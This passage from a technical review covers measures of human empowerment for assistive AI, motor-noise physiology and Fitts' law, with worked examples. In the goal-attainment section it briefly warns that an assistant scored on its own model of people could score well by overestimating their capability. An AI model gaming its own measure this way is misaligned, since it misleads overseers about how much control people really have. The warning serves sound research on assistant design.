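### Influence under the person's actual behaviour

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* drops the maximum over strategies and measures the influence of the actions that the person really takes. It calls the result effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | Sₜ) ]

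S⁺ is a state some random number of steps in the future, and γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later moments. The assistant learns numerical summaries of states and actions from experience, so it doesn't need to simulate the world. It uses these summaries to estimate how many times more likely the future state is given the person's action than without knowing that action. The logarithm of that ratio is the assistant's reward, and the average reward is the mutual information in the formula.

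Effective empowerment is calculated from a person's real behaviour, so options they rarely use count for little. Someone who has sixteen reliable buttons but uses only four of them, equally often, has 4 bits of empowerment and 2 bits of effective empowerment. The lower figure seems right if they don't know what the other twelve buttons do, but wrong if one of the twelve is an emergency button. A person who presses one of two buttons 99 times in 100 has only 0.08 bits of effective empowerment, which gives the assistant little reason to keep the other button.

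Effective empowerment does not penalise bad choices either. A person who presses two reliable buttons at random gets the full 1 bit, and so does a person who always presses the button they need, if they need each equally often. Slips lower the score only if the assistant can observe the intended command.

The tests used simulated people. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, the assistant worked with a program trained to imitate human players. The assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens. An assistant that moved at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3, and one that used the variance proxy scored 36.7, 5.7 and 5.1. The method scales to larger worlds than the proxy does. None of these tests varied how precisely the simulated person acted, and the method assumes that the assistant can see the person's actions.

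Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, tried to measure noise in the person's choices directly. Scrambling the letters on a keyboard leaves its capacity unchanged, since every key still produces its own character, but typing becomes much harder. They assume that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, because they get confused or try things out. Their score adds the information that flows from the state s to the command x to the information that flows from the command to the next state s′:

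score = I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

The first term falls when commands become noisier in a given state, but the second rises by the same amount, so the noise H(x | s) cancels out of the total. On any keyboard with one character per key, the score is H(x), the variety of the keys pressed, no matter how confused the typist is.

The score still did fairly well in practice. Reddy and colleagues applied it to about 540,000 time steps of recordings of people typing with their eyes, moving a simulated arm and playing Lunar Lander, and found an average rank correlation of 0.43 with task performance. In a study of 12 people using a mouse whose direction the software had rotated, the correlation was 0.87. The learned interface usually ended up with either no rotation or a half turn, which people find easy to reverse in their heads. These results support the score, but there is little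 evidence that it works by detecting noisy commands.

One set of Lunar Lander recordings gave a strongly negative correlation at first. The copilot ignored many of the player's commands to prevent crashes, which reduced the player's influence on the next moment but increased it later on. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues instead measured influence on the end of the game. The measure's time horizon has to match the period over which the person wants control, and a designer has to know that period in advance.

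### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham start from the goals a person might have. For each possible goal g, the assistant uses a model of how the person would behave if they pursued it, and computes the probability that they would succeed, with a discount γ for delay:

C(s, g) = 1 if state s satisfies g, and otherwise γ × the expected value of C(s′, g)

If the game ends without success, C is 0. Goal-attainment power adds these up over all the goals, with an exponent ζ greater than 1:

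I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Because the probabilities come from a model of behaviour, slips and bad choices both lower them. With the two-button panel and ζ = 2, the person has log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.70 bits whether slips or bad choices make one press in ten wrong.

With ζ = 2, the coarse touch dial scores higher than the fine one, which reverses their ranking by capacity. The person hits the intended sector on the fine dial 38.3% of the time, which gives log₂(16 × 0.383²), or 1.23 bits. On the coarse dial they hit it 95.4% of the time, which gives log₂(4 × 0.954²), or 1.87 bits. The table also shows two variations. All values are for a spread of 1 cm, with no discount for delay.

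| Measure | Fine dial (16 sectors) | Coarse dial (4 sectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1.90 bits | 1.69 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 1 | 2.62 bits | 1.93 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 | 1.23 bits | 1.87 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2, one correction allowed | 2.62 bits | 1.99 bits |

Capacity favours the fine dial because it doesn't require the person to hit every sector reliably. Someone who aimed only at every fourth sector would still have 1.79 of the 1.90 bits. Goal-attainment power counts every sector as a goal and squares the probability of hitting it, which reduces 0.383 to 0.147. The fine dial's sixteen unreliable sectors therefore count as about 2.3 options in total, and the coarse dial's four reliable sectors as about 3.6.

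Heitzig and Potham make the link to capacity exact. For a perfectly rational person whose goals are the possible outcomes, goal-attainment power is at least as large as

max over p(a) of [ I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) H(S | A) ]

which is capacity with a charge for the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. With ζ = 2, this comes to −0.21 bits for the fine dial and 1.38 for the coarse one. The bound no longer holds if the person chooses imperfectly, since goal-attainment power then falls and the other side stays the same.

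The reversal depends on ζ, the candidate goals and whether the press can be taken back. The coarse dial scores higher only if ζ is above about 1.5. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by symmetry. If k outcomes come up at random whatever the person does, ζ = 2 gives −log₂ k bits, the negative of the log₂ k bits that complete control would give. If the candidate goals were the dial's four quarters instead of its sixteen sectors, the person could aim for the middle of a quarter on either dial, and both would score 1.87. A single chance to correct a miss puts the fine dial well ahead again, as the last row of the table shows.

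Noise in the person's choices leads to different advice from noise in their hand. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who picks from a menu of k items, each leading to a different outcome, and whose chance of picking an item is proportional to e^β if they want it and to 1 if they don't. The larger β is, the better they choose. An assistant that maximised capacity would make the menu as long as possible. One that maximises goal-attainment power offers about

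k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

items. With β = 3, the person would pick correctly between two items 95% of the time, and the best menu for ζ = 2 has about 19 items. They would get the one they wanted only 53% of the time. That is a long way from the reliability of 90% or 95% that a designer might want. For the best menu to reach about 90% reliability, ζ would have to be about 7, which leaves only three items for this person.

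They also work out when an assistant should ask for confirmation. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the assistant starts again if the answers don't match. With γ = 0.99, the discounted chance of getting the right result is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once, and slightly lower if it asks twice. An assistant that maximised capacity would have no reason to ask, because the capacity formula assumes the person never gives the wrong command.

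This is the only measure here that handles both kinds of imprecision and rewards reliability, but Heitzig and Potham have so far developed only the theory and run no experiments. They also warn that the model of the person could become convenient but inaccurate, a kind of wishful thinking. An assistant scored on its own estimate of how capable people are could score well by overestimating them.

### How the measures relate

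In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that several of these quantities form a chain. Write G for the person's goal, ξ for the sequence of states that follows, and A for their actions:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ closed-loop capacity

B is a lower bound on capacity, calculated from goal-attainment power. If a person usually attains whichever goal they pursue, an observer who sees the outcome can usually guess the goal, so the outcome must carry information about it. This information, I(G; ξ), is called goal revelation. It can't exceed the directed information I(A → ξ), because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Capacity is at least as large as the directed information, because it is a maximum over strategies that include the person's actual behaviour. The bound requires that the candidate goals are equally likely and that no outcome satisfies two of them.

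None of the inequalities holds in reverse. The switchboard in the first section has 9 bits of capacity but no attainable goals, so high capacity doesn't guarantee that a person can achieve any goal. The paper's example for goal revelation is a person with two goals and an interface that delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. Swapping the wires leaves goal revelation at 0.9 bits, since an observer can still tell which goal the person was after, but the person never gets what they want.

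Capacity and goal revelation ranked the same state best in 57.8% of 1,000 randomly generated one-step worlds with 50 states each. Goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. The simulated person always chose the best action, so these figures include noise in the world but not in the person's choices.

A second floor needs only statistics from a log of how people use a system, provided that the log records what each person was trying to do. If p is the rate at which people attain the goal they pursue, and q is the rate at which they would satisfy a goal by chance, then goal revelation is at least

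p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the fine dial, p is 0.383 and q is 1/16, and the floor is 0.63 bits. For the coarse dial, the floor is 1.66 bits. If the person wants each sector equally often, the true goal revelation is 1.90 bits for the fine dial and 1.69 bits for the coarse dial. The floor is therefore close to the true value when the control is reliable and far below it when it isn't.

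As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the lower bound from goal-attainment power is less secure, because it holds for the person in the assistant's model and applies to the actual person only as far as the model is accurate. If an assistant assumes a spread of 0.5 cm for someone whose spread is 1 cm, it computes 2.90 bits of goal-attainment power for the fine dial and 2.00 for the coarse one. It installs the fine dial, which leaves the person with 1.23 bits when the coarse one would have given them 1.87. To choose correctly, the assistant needs to know whether the person's spread is above or below about 0.75 cm.

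## Laboratory measurements of noise in movement

To judge what a person can do with a control, an assistant needs to know how much their movements vary and what increases that variation. Physiologists have measured this for decades, mostly in tasks that hold everything still except the muscle under study. They largely agree on how noise grows with force, but disagree about how much of the scatter in ordinary movement comes from the muscles and the nerves that drive them.

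### Holding a steady force

In an isometric task, a person pushes against a sensor that doesn't move, so the experimenter can record force without the complications of a moving limb. Schmidt and colleagues found in 1979 that the standard deviation of the force increases linearly with the force, as Hamilton, Jones and Wolpert (2004) recount in *The scaling of motor noise with muscle strength and motor unit number in humans*.

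Jones, Hamilton and Wolpert (2002), in *Sources of Signal-Dependent Noise During Isometric Force Production*, measured how steadily five adults could push with the thumb. Splints let them push only with its last joint, and a cursor on a screen showed their force. The participants moved the cursor to a target. After three seconds the cursor and target disappeared, and the participants tried to keep up the same effort for four more seconds. They did this six times at each of six forces, from about 20% to 70% of their maximum, which averaged 12.7 newtons. The standard deviation of the force over those four seconds rose as the force increased. Extrapolated to the maximum force, it averaged 2.3% of that force, ranging from 0.9% in one person to 4.5% in another.

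The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If it is constant, doubling the force doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. In a count of random events, by contrast, the variance is proportional to the mean, so the standard deviation grows only as the square root of the mean. Jones and colleagues distinguished the two patterns by plotting the logarithm of the standard deviation against the logarithm of the force. A slope of 1 means that the standard deviation is proportional to the force, and a slope of 0.5 means that the variance is proportional to it. The average slope was 1.05, but individual slopes ranged from 0.62 to 1.86. Proportional noise is therefore a reasonable default, but an assistant with enough data on one person would do better to fit that person's slope.

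Jones and colleagues then made the same muscle contract by stimulating it electrically through the skin. The standard deviation no longer rose with the force, showing no significant trend in four of the five participants and falling in the fifth. Extrapolated to the maximum force, it averaged 0.4% of that force. The growth of noise with force must therefore depend on how the nervous system drives the muscle. A motor unit is one nerve cell in the spinal cord and the muscle fibres it controls, and the body normally recruits small units before large ones. In a simulation of 120 motor units, noise grew in proportion to force when the units joined in that order, but only as the square root of force when they joined in random order.

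### Stronger joints are steadier

Hamilton and colleagues ran a similar task at four joints in six adults, with forces from 5% to 55% of each joint's maximum. The coefficient of variation fell about 3.5-fold on average from the thumb to the elbow. The table gives one participant's results. The last column shows how many force levels in that range stay two standard deviations clear of each other, based on the fitted noise. This is the same rule used earlier for the force-sensitive control.

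| Joint | Coefficient of variation | Separate force levels |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | 3.3% | 21 |
| First finger | 2.2% | 34 |
| Wrist | 1.3% | 46 |
| Elbow | 0.5% | 55 |

The elbow's coefficient of variation is less than a sixth of the thumb's, but the elbow has less than three times as many levels. This is because the elbow also had a noise floor of about 0.1% of its maximum, which matters most at low forces. Without that floor, the same rule would give the elbow 120 levels.

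Across the six participants, stronger joints were less noisy, but a joint had to be about 15 times as strong as another to have half its coefficient of variation. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to stronger muscles having more motor units, since many small random contributions average out better than a few. In their simulations, a muscle with 160 motor units had a coefficient of variation of 2.1% and one with 320 had 1.5%. A designer could therefore give someone finer control over force by letting them push with the wrist instead of the thumb, if the device doesn't need the thumb's dexterity.

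The level counts are far too high for a real control panel, though. Both studies removed slow drift before calculating the standard deviation, but force drifts when people can't see it. They also measured how much force varies while someone holds it, whereas an assistant needs an estimate of how far each new press lands from the force the person intended.

### From noise to smooth movement

In 1998 Harris and Wolpert offered an explanation for why people's movements are so alike. They assumed that the nerve signals driving the muscles carry noise with a standard deviation proportional to the size of the signal. The resulting errors accumulate during a movement, so the hand or eye ends up in a different place each time a person repeats it. Harris and Wolpert proposed that, of all the commands that would reach the target in the time available, people use the one with the smallest variance in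 final position.

A simplified example shows why this favours smooth movement. Suppose reaching a target takes a total command of 10 units, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the command. A single burst of 10 units has a standard deviation of 1. If the command is split into ten steps of 1 unit, each step has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and the ten variances add up to 0.1. Splitting the command therefore cuts the standard deviation of the endpoint from 1 to 0.32.

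The benefit of splitting a movement into small steps depends on the standard deviation of the noise being proportional to the command. If the variance were proportional to the command, ten steps would be as noisy as one burst. If every step added the same noise whatever its size, ten steps would have ten times the variance of one burst, and the best strategy would be to move as fast as possible.

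In a real arm, early and late commands affect the final position differently, so Harris and Wolpert calculated the best commands for models of the eye and arm that included inertia, viscosity and muscle lag. For a 10-degree eye movement lasting 50 milliseconds, accelerating and then braking as hard as possible reaches the target on average, but with more scatter than a smoother command. The best command gave a symmetrical, bell-shaped speed profile like the ones people produce. The arm model gave the same shape, which barely changed when they doubled or halved the arm's inertia, viscosity or muscle lags.

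The trade-off between speed and accuracy follows from the same assumption. If the person in the example has time for only five steps of 2 units each, the variance rises to 0.2 and the spread to 0.45. To hit a narrower target, they have to take longer. Harris and Wolpert calculated the shortest arm movement that would land on a target 95% of the time, and the durations followed Fitts' law.

A person's endpoint spread therefore varies with the distance and pace of the movement, so the 1 cm spread assumed for the touch dials would hold only for a certain combination of the two.

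### Keeping clear of an obstacle

Hamilton and Wolpert (2002), in *Controlling the Statistics of Action*, tested the theory on a harder task, using data that Sabes and Jordan had collected from five people. The participants moved a hand around a wedge that stuck out 8 cm from the direct line between two targets 25 cm apart. Their paths were lopsided, and the point closest to the wedge shifted in a regular way as the experimenters rotated the layout.

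Hamilton and Wolpert simulated a two-joint arm with proportional noise. They searched for the path with the smallest error at the target among those that kept the chance of touching the wedge below 2.3% at every moment. The simulated paths were lopsided in the same directions and by about the same amount as the real ones, with no significant difference on either measure. Theories that leave out noise and assume people minimise jerkiness predict that people will pass as close to the wedge as they can, but people keep further away.

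With five people, finding no significant difference is weak confirmation. Hamilton and Wolpert also chose the noise level and the collision limit instead of measuring them, although the preferred direction hardly changed when they varied both. The simulated paths scattered more than the real ones, possibly because people corrected their movements along the way and the simulation didn't.

The simulation's main noise level was 22% of the command, about ten times the 2.3% measured in the thumb. The two figures describe different stages of movement. The simulation draws new noise every 9.8 milliseconds, so if a person held a constant command for the 736 milliseconds of the reach, 22% noise per step would average out to about 2.5%. Muscles also smooth out fast fluctuations. *Neural Control Adaptation to Motor Noise Manipulation* gives coefficients of variation of 10% to 30% for the firing of motor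 nerve cells and typically less than 6% for steady force. The right noise level for a simulated user therefore depends on the time step. Using 22% in a simulation with steps ten times as long would make the scatter about three times too large.

### Where the variability comes from

An assistant that simulates a person also has to decide which stages of a movement to make noisy. *The role of execution noise in movement variability* (2004) describes experiments where people moved a hand they couldn't see to visual targets in 32 directions. The endpoints varied up to twice as much in some directions as in others. Errors in planning couldn't explain this pattern, but noise in carrying out the movement could, if it combined a part that grows with the size of the motor command, a constant part and random variation in timing. But the experimenters designed the task to keep errors of planning and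 perception small, so the results are weak evidence of how large those errors are in everyday movement.

Recordings from monkeys suggest that variability in planning also contributes to variability in movement. Churchland and colleagues measured activity in motor areas of the brain while monkeys prepared to reach, and later papers summarise the result differently. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* attributes at least 30% of the variability in behaviour to variation in this activity, while *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance* attributes half of the variability in the speed profiles of reaches to it. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* compares brain activity before reaches to large and small targets, and argues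 that noise in the muscles isn't the only cause of Fitts' law.

Errors in perception may also make movement vary. *A sensory source for motor variation* studied primates' eyes as they followed a moving target, and traced nearly 92% of the variance in eye movement to errors in estimating the target's motion. The share is probably lower for a hand, because the eye is light and does little in this task except follow what it sees.

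Even the steady-force results may have a different explanation. In *Force variability is mostly not motor noise* (2021), Nagamori, Laine and colleagues argue that older simulations, including the one Jones and colleagues used, leave out important physiology. Their new model of a shin muscle includes the stretch of the tendon and the way rapid twitches fuse into a smooth pull. In this model, random firing and unfused twitches can't account for most of the variability in force or for its growth with force. Nagamori and colleagues attribute most of the variability to how the nervous system controls force, including its use of feedback, and point out that visual feedback and physical activity both change how much force varies. The model weakens the claim that the earlier measurements show a fixed physical limit of the muscles, though it doesn't undermine the measurements themselves.

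Each account calls for a different simulation of the person. If the noise is in execution, the simulation should add an error to every command, in proportion to its size, and the person will do better with lighter or slower controls. If the noise is in planning, the simulation should choose a slightly wrong plan before each movement starts, and lighter or slower controls will help less. Some planning errors are also systematic. Van Beers (2009) notes that people often miss in a consistent way when they can't see their hand, and an interface could estimate this bias and subtract it. If the problem is perception, the simulation should give the person a wrong idea of where the target is, and a clearer display will help more than a filter for tremor.

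Suppose someone's 1 cm spread on the touch dial combines an execution error with a standard deviation of 0.8 cm and a perceptual error of 0.6 cm. They hit the intended fine sector 38% of the time. Eliminating the execution error would raise this to 60%, and eliminating the perceptual error would raise it to 47%. A log of where their presses land isn't enough to tell which change would help more.

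### Errors that people leave alone

The obstacle simulation had no feedback, but people watch and feel their movements and correct them. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, worked out the best way to do this when corrections are themselves noisy. They found that a person should correct a deviation only if it interferes with the task, because other corrections take effort and add noise without any benefit.

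The derivation starts from the remaining cost v, which is the expected cost of finishing the task from the current state if the person does as well as possible from then on. It includes both error and effort. For movement in one direction, the best command is

u = −B v′ / (R + C² v″)

B is how strongly a command moves the hand, R is the cost of effort, and C is the noise per unit of command. v′ and v″ are the slope and curvature of the remaining cost. Where a deviation makes no difference to the task, the slope is zero, so the command is zero too. A larger C makes the command smaller, so people with noisier muscles should correct more gently. An assistant therefore shouldn't conclude from weak corrections that a person doesn't mind where they end up.

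Todorov and Jordan simulated two points that started 20 cm apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. The points always stopped close together, but the meeting place varied a lot between attempts. They also simulated a movement through two intermediate targets. The path varied least at those targets, and making one of them smaller reduced the variation there.

Raw variability can greatly overstate how much control a person has lost. Suppose someone is putting the cap back on a pen. Over many attempts, the place where their hands meet varies with a standard deviation of 3 cm, but the error in lining up the cap with the pen has a standard deviation of only 0.3 cm. If the cap goes on whenever the error is under 0.6 cm, they succeed 95% of the time. An assistant that logs each hand separately measures a standard deviation of 3 cm for both. If it simulates the hands as independent,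 the alignment error has a standard deviation of 4.2 cm and the simulated person succeeds 11% of the time, so the assistant would take over a task that the person does almost perfectly.

The 3 cm doesn't measure how well the person could choose a meeting place, either, because they weren't trying to choose one. To find out, the assistant would have to observe them when the place matters.

An assistant can also do harm by smoothing out harmless variation. Todorov and Jordan show that a controller generally achieves its goal less well when it must also follow a set path. A shared-control system that pulls someone back to their average path would add the same kind of requirement.

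Valero Cuevas et al. (2009) recorded from all seven muscles of the index finger while people pressed with a set force, and found that the nervous system preferentially controls the aspects of muscle activity that matter to the task. Most of the evidence for this principle comes from watching behaviour instead. In *Random walk of motor planning in task-irrelevant dimensions*, van Beers, Brenner and Smeets (2013) report that plans drift randomly from one movement to the next in ways that don't affect the result. Because a random walk spreads further over time, a longer log of movements could make the same person look less precise.

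### What brief tasks leave out

All participants in the thumb and joint studies were healthy adults under 40. Each push lasted seconds, with breaks to prevent fatigue and straps to hold the rest of the arm still. The studies therefore excluded much of what affects a person using a device at home, such as tiredness, pain, an awkward posture or medication wearing off.

*Intention tremor and deficits of sensory feedback control in multiple sclerosis* describes a pilot study that adapted the task of Jones and colleagues for patients, using the elbow and five targets from 4 to 12 newton-metres. Hamilton and colleagues found that weaker joints are noisier even in healthy people, so setting the same targets for everyone makes it hard to separate weakness from other causes of noise.

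Holding a steady force is also only a small part of using a control. To select a button, a person has to choose it, move to it and stop there, often within a time limit, and the noise in each stage affects the others. A coefficient of variation for the thumb can help set the noise in a simulated user, but it isn't enough to calculate the chance that a real person will hit a particular button in the second before it disappears.

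## Laboratory measurements of speed, accuracy and information rate

People slow down when they have to reach further or hit something smaller. The psychologist Paul Fitts measured this trade-off in 1954, and researchers still test pointing devices with versions of his experiment. His participants tapped a stylus back and forth between two targets as fast as they could. Fitts varied the width of the targets, W, and the distance between them, D. He used a 1-ounce and a 1-pound stylus, and ran two other experiments in which people transferred discs and pins. One explanation for this trade-off is that noise grows with the motor command, as described in the previous section.

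### Fitts' law

Fitts expressed the difficulty of each movement in bits, by loose analogy with Shannon's theory of noisy channels:

index of difficulty = log₂(2D/W)

The current international standard for testing pointing devices uses a later form, which MacKenzie proposed:

index of difficulty = log₂(D/W + 1)

For a 16 cm reach, the original form gives 5 bits for a 1 cm target and 3 bits for a 4 cm target, while the later form gives 4.09 and 2.32 bits. Both forms depend only on the ratio of distance to width, so each gives the same difficulty for a 4 cm reach to a 1 cm target as for a 16 cm reach to a 4 cm target.

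Fitts' law states that movement time rises in a straight line with difficulty:

movement time = a + b × index of difficulty

The constants a and b differ between people and devices, so they have to be estimated from data. Gori and Rioul (2018), in *A Kinematic Information-Theoretic Transmission Scheme for Goal-Directed Movements*, refitted Fitts' tapping results and found that each doubling of D/W added about 0.093 seconds with the light stylus and 0.101 with the heavy one. The disc results fit the law less well, because longer movements took more time even when D/W was the same.

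Throughput is the index of difficulty divided by movement time, in bits per second. Someone who rushes and keeps missing would score high, so the standard replaces the target width W with an effective width, 4.133 times the standard deviation of the endpoints. If the endpoints follow a bell curve, about 96% of them would fall within a target of that width.

Suppose a person takes 0.5 seconds to reach for the 1 cm target 16 cm away, and their endpoints have a standard deviation of 1 cm, so they hit the target 38% of the time. Using the target's actual width, their throughput is 8.2 bits per second. Using their effective width of 4.13 cm lowers the difficulty to 2.28 bits and the throughput to 4.6 bits per second.

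*An Error Model for Pointing Based on Fitts' Law* points out that some studies define throughput as 1/b instead. The two definitions can give very different numbers for the same data.

### A mouse and a headband

Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested a commercial headband for people who can't use their hands. Its six forehead electrodes pick up signals from the facial muscles and the eyes, and weaker ones from the brain. The wearer clicks by tensing the jaw, moves the pointer up or down by tensing or relaxing the forehead, and moves it sideways with the eyes.

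The 48 participants were students aged 21 to 48 with no disabilities and no experience of such devices. They trained with the headband for about an hour and came back a week later for the test. In the one-dimensional task they clicked back and forth between two circles, eight times at each of five levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Mouse: time | Headband: time | Mouse: throughput | Headband: throughput |
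|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 bits | 0.74 s | 10.88 s | 4.91 bits/s | 0.32 bits/s |
| 2.10 bits | 0.55 s | 10.69 s | 6.31 bits/s | 0.35 bits/s |
| 2.30 bits | 0.58 s | 10.48 s | 6.37 bits/s | 0.39 bits/s |
| 3.20 bits | 0.72 s | 13.79 s | 6.28 bits/s | 0.38 bits/s |
| 4.10 bits | 0.86 s | 18.25 s | 6.26 bits/s | 0.33 bits/s |

In a two-dimensional task with eight circles in a ring, average throughput was 5.17 bits per second with the mouse and 0.43 with the headband.

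The fitted line for movement time with the mouse in one dimension was 0.44 + 0.09 × difficulty. Defining throughput as 1/b, where b is the slope of the line, would give 11 bits per second, nearly twice the average of 6.03 that Pino and colleagues calculated from effective widths. For the headband, 1/b gives 0.29 instead of 0.35. An assistant that combines throughputs from different studies has to check which definition each study used.

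The study probably understates what a practised headband user could do. Everyone used the mouse first and had years of experience with it. Pino and colleagues averaged the times of successful clicks only and did not report how often people missed, so the results give little indication of how reliable a selection is.

These rates could be far too high for people with motor impairments. In a small 2003 study that Pino and colleagues cite, mouse users with motor impairments reached 1.12 bits per second, compared with 5.81 for those without. With an earlier device from the same company, the two groups reached 0.08 and 0.18, respectively.

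### Which targets a deadline rules out

Two people who see the same panel may have different usable options. Suppose each has to reach 16 cm, and one has a throughput of 5 bits per second, close to the mouse users, while the other has 0.4, close to the headband users. Dividing difficulty by throughput gives these times:

| Target width | Difficulty | At 5 bits/s | At 0.4 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
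| 0.5 cm | 5.04 bits | 1.0 s | 12.6 s |
| 1 cm | 4.09 bits | 0.8 s | 10.2 s |
| 2 cm | 3.17 bits | 0.6 s | 7.9 s |
| 4 cm | 2.32 bits | 0.5 s | 5.8 s |

The second person can use two targets if the panel closes after 9 seconds, only the 4 cm target if it closes after 7 seconds, and none if it closes after 5 seconds. The first person can use all four targets until the deadline falls to about a second.

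The gap grows over a sequence of targets. Selecting five 1 cm targets in a row, each 16 cm from the last, takes the first person about 4 seconds and the second person about 51 seconds.

These times are averages, and someone whose average time equals the deadline will be late on roughly half their attempts. If an option has to be 95% reliable, the deadline must be well above their average time.

The headband times are also too short. Dividing difficulty by throughput assumes that the intercept of the fitted line, a, is zero, and averaging people's rates gives more weight to fast people than averaging their times does. The headband's fitted line in one dimension, 3.63 + 3.40 × difficulty, predicts 17.5 seconds for the 1 cm target and 11.5 seconds for the 4 cm one. On that estimate, a 9-second deadline leaves the second person with no usable target. An assistant that has measured times or a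 fitted line for the person should use those instead of a single throughput figure.

A deadline can also change the trade-off. In Fitts' task, the target sets the accuracy and people try to minimise their time. *A mathematical description of the speed/accuracy trade-off of aimed movement* notes that Fitts' law fails in tasks where people try to minimise their spread instead, such as the rapid movements studied by Schmidt and colleagues, in which spread grew roughly in proportion to speed.

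Suppose the first person normally hits the 1 cm target 96% of the time in 0.8 seconds but now has only 0.4 seconds. Fitts' law with the effective width predicts a spread of 1.24 cm, so they would hit the target 31% of the time. Under Schmidt's rule, the spread doubles with the speed to 0.48 cm, and they would hit it 70% of the time. Gori and Rioul report that Schmidt's method of deciding when a movement had ended left no chance for late corrections. Schmidt's rule is therefore better for very fast movements, and Fitts' law for movements slow enough to correct.

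### Is throughput a channel capacity?

Throughput measured in Fitts' task is not a channel capacity, though both can be expressed in bits per second. Multiplying it by the time available therefore does not give the capacity needed for an empowerment calculation. Capacity is a maximum over all the ways of choosing inputs, but people in Fitts' task don't choose their targets. They alternate between two, so an observer who knows the task learns nothing new from seeing which target a person taps.

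The bits in the index of difficulty describe a choice the person could have made among targets. Seventeen 1 cm targets fit side by side if the first is centred on the starting point and the last 16 cm away. Choosing one of seventeen equally likely targets takes log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits.

*Speed-accuracy tradeoff of aimed movement* builds a model on this idea. In the model, the index of difficulty is both the entropy of the choice and the capacity of a channel that makes no errors. If the person misses at a rate ε, the index is multiplied by (1 − ε). For the person who hits the 1 cm target 38% of the time, that gives 1.57 bits, compared with 2.28 bits using the effective width.

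The paper distinguishes capacity, a mathematical limit, from throughput, an average of performance, so it recommends using people's minimum movement times rather than their averages. That makes sense for finding the limits of the motor system, but an assistant that estimated someone's control from their fastest times would count options they could reach only occasionally.

Gori and Rioul's kinematic model adds feedback, and its throughput equals a capacity for part of the movement. They reanalysed recordings of 16 people moving a stylus 15 cm to a line, under five instructions ranging from maximum speed to maximum accuracy, and of 12 people moving a mouse between targets with difficulties of 2 to 8 bits. They lined up each person's repeated movements and calculated how much the position varied at each moment. The spread grew for the first 0.2 to 0.35 seconds, while the hand or cursor covered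 about 70% of the distance, and then shrank as the person approached the target.

In the model, the brain sends the remaining distance to the limb through a channel with Gaussian noise. It then sees how far the limb moved, sends the new remaining distance, and repeats. If the person uses the channel as well as possible, each round divides the variance of the position by 1 + P/N, where P is the signal power and N is the noise variance. Each round therefore removes ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits of uncertainty, which is the capacity of the Gaussian channel. Over time, the spread shrinks as

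σ(t) = σ₀ × 2^(−Ct)

where σ₀ is the spread at the start of the homing-in phase, t is the time since then and C is the capacity in bits per second. At 5 bits per second, the spread halves every 0.2 seconds.

Measured C averaged 4.9 bits per second with the stylus and 6.3 with the mouse. Distance, target width and instructions did not significantly affect it. In the stylus data, the first phase lasted 0.21 seconds on average and ended with a spread of 2 cm. To keep 96% of endpoints inside a 1 cm target, the person has to reduce that spread to 0.24 cm, which takes another 0.62 seconds. The total time is 0.83 seconds, compared with 0.42 for a 4 cm target. Both are close to the times for 5 bits per second in the table above.

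Throughput equals capacity here only if the noise is Gaussian, the person sees the position of their hand perfectly and they use the channel optimally. Gori and Rioul advise caution about their own evidence for the Gaussian assumption. Capacity varied more between people than with the task, so an assistant would do better to measure it for each person.

Multiplying even a true capacity per second by time doesn't always give empowerment. Someone who spends ten seconds pressing a four-button light control ends up with one of four settings, which is 2 bits, because each press overwrites the last. Multiplying 5 bits per second by ten seconds would give 50 bits.

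Throughput is more useful for setting the noise model. Rearranging the effective-width formula gives the spread of a reach over distance D in time t:

σ = D / (4.133 × (2^(throughput × t) − 1))

At 5 bits per second, a 16 cm reach has a spread of 0.83 cm if it lasts half a second and 0.12 cm if it lasts a second. Earlier sections assumed a 1 cm spread for the touch dials, which corresponds to a 16 cm reach lasting 0.46 seconds at 5 bits per second, or 5.7 seconds at 0.4 bits per second. The assistant can use the spread to work out how often the person would hit each target, and then calculate capacity or goal-attainment power.

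### Ten bits per second

Fitts' law covers single aimed movements. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a fast typist typing 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. An earlier section counted ten keystrokes on a 30-key keyboard as 49 bits, but Zheng and Meister count about 10, because English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down drastically when typing random characters.

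Tasks that involve less movement give similar figures. A champion at blindfolded Rubik's cube solving inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits, 1,467 in five minutes, comes to 4.9 bits per second, and the record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards comes to about 18 bits per second.

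Their other figures range from about 5 bits per second for choosing which key to press when a light comes on to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Speech comes to 39, though that figure still includes much of the redundancy in language. They describe many of the numbers as rough estimates, probably reliable to within a factor of two. At least one, the 7 bits per second for expert Tetris players, looks low on their own assumptions. These players place three or four pieces a second, each in one of up to 36 ways, which works out at 16 to 21 bits per second.

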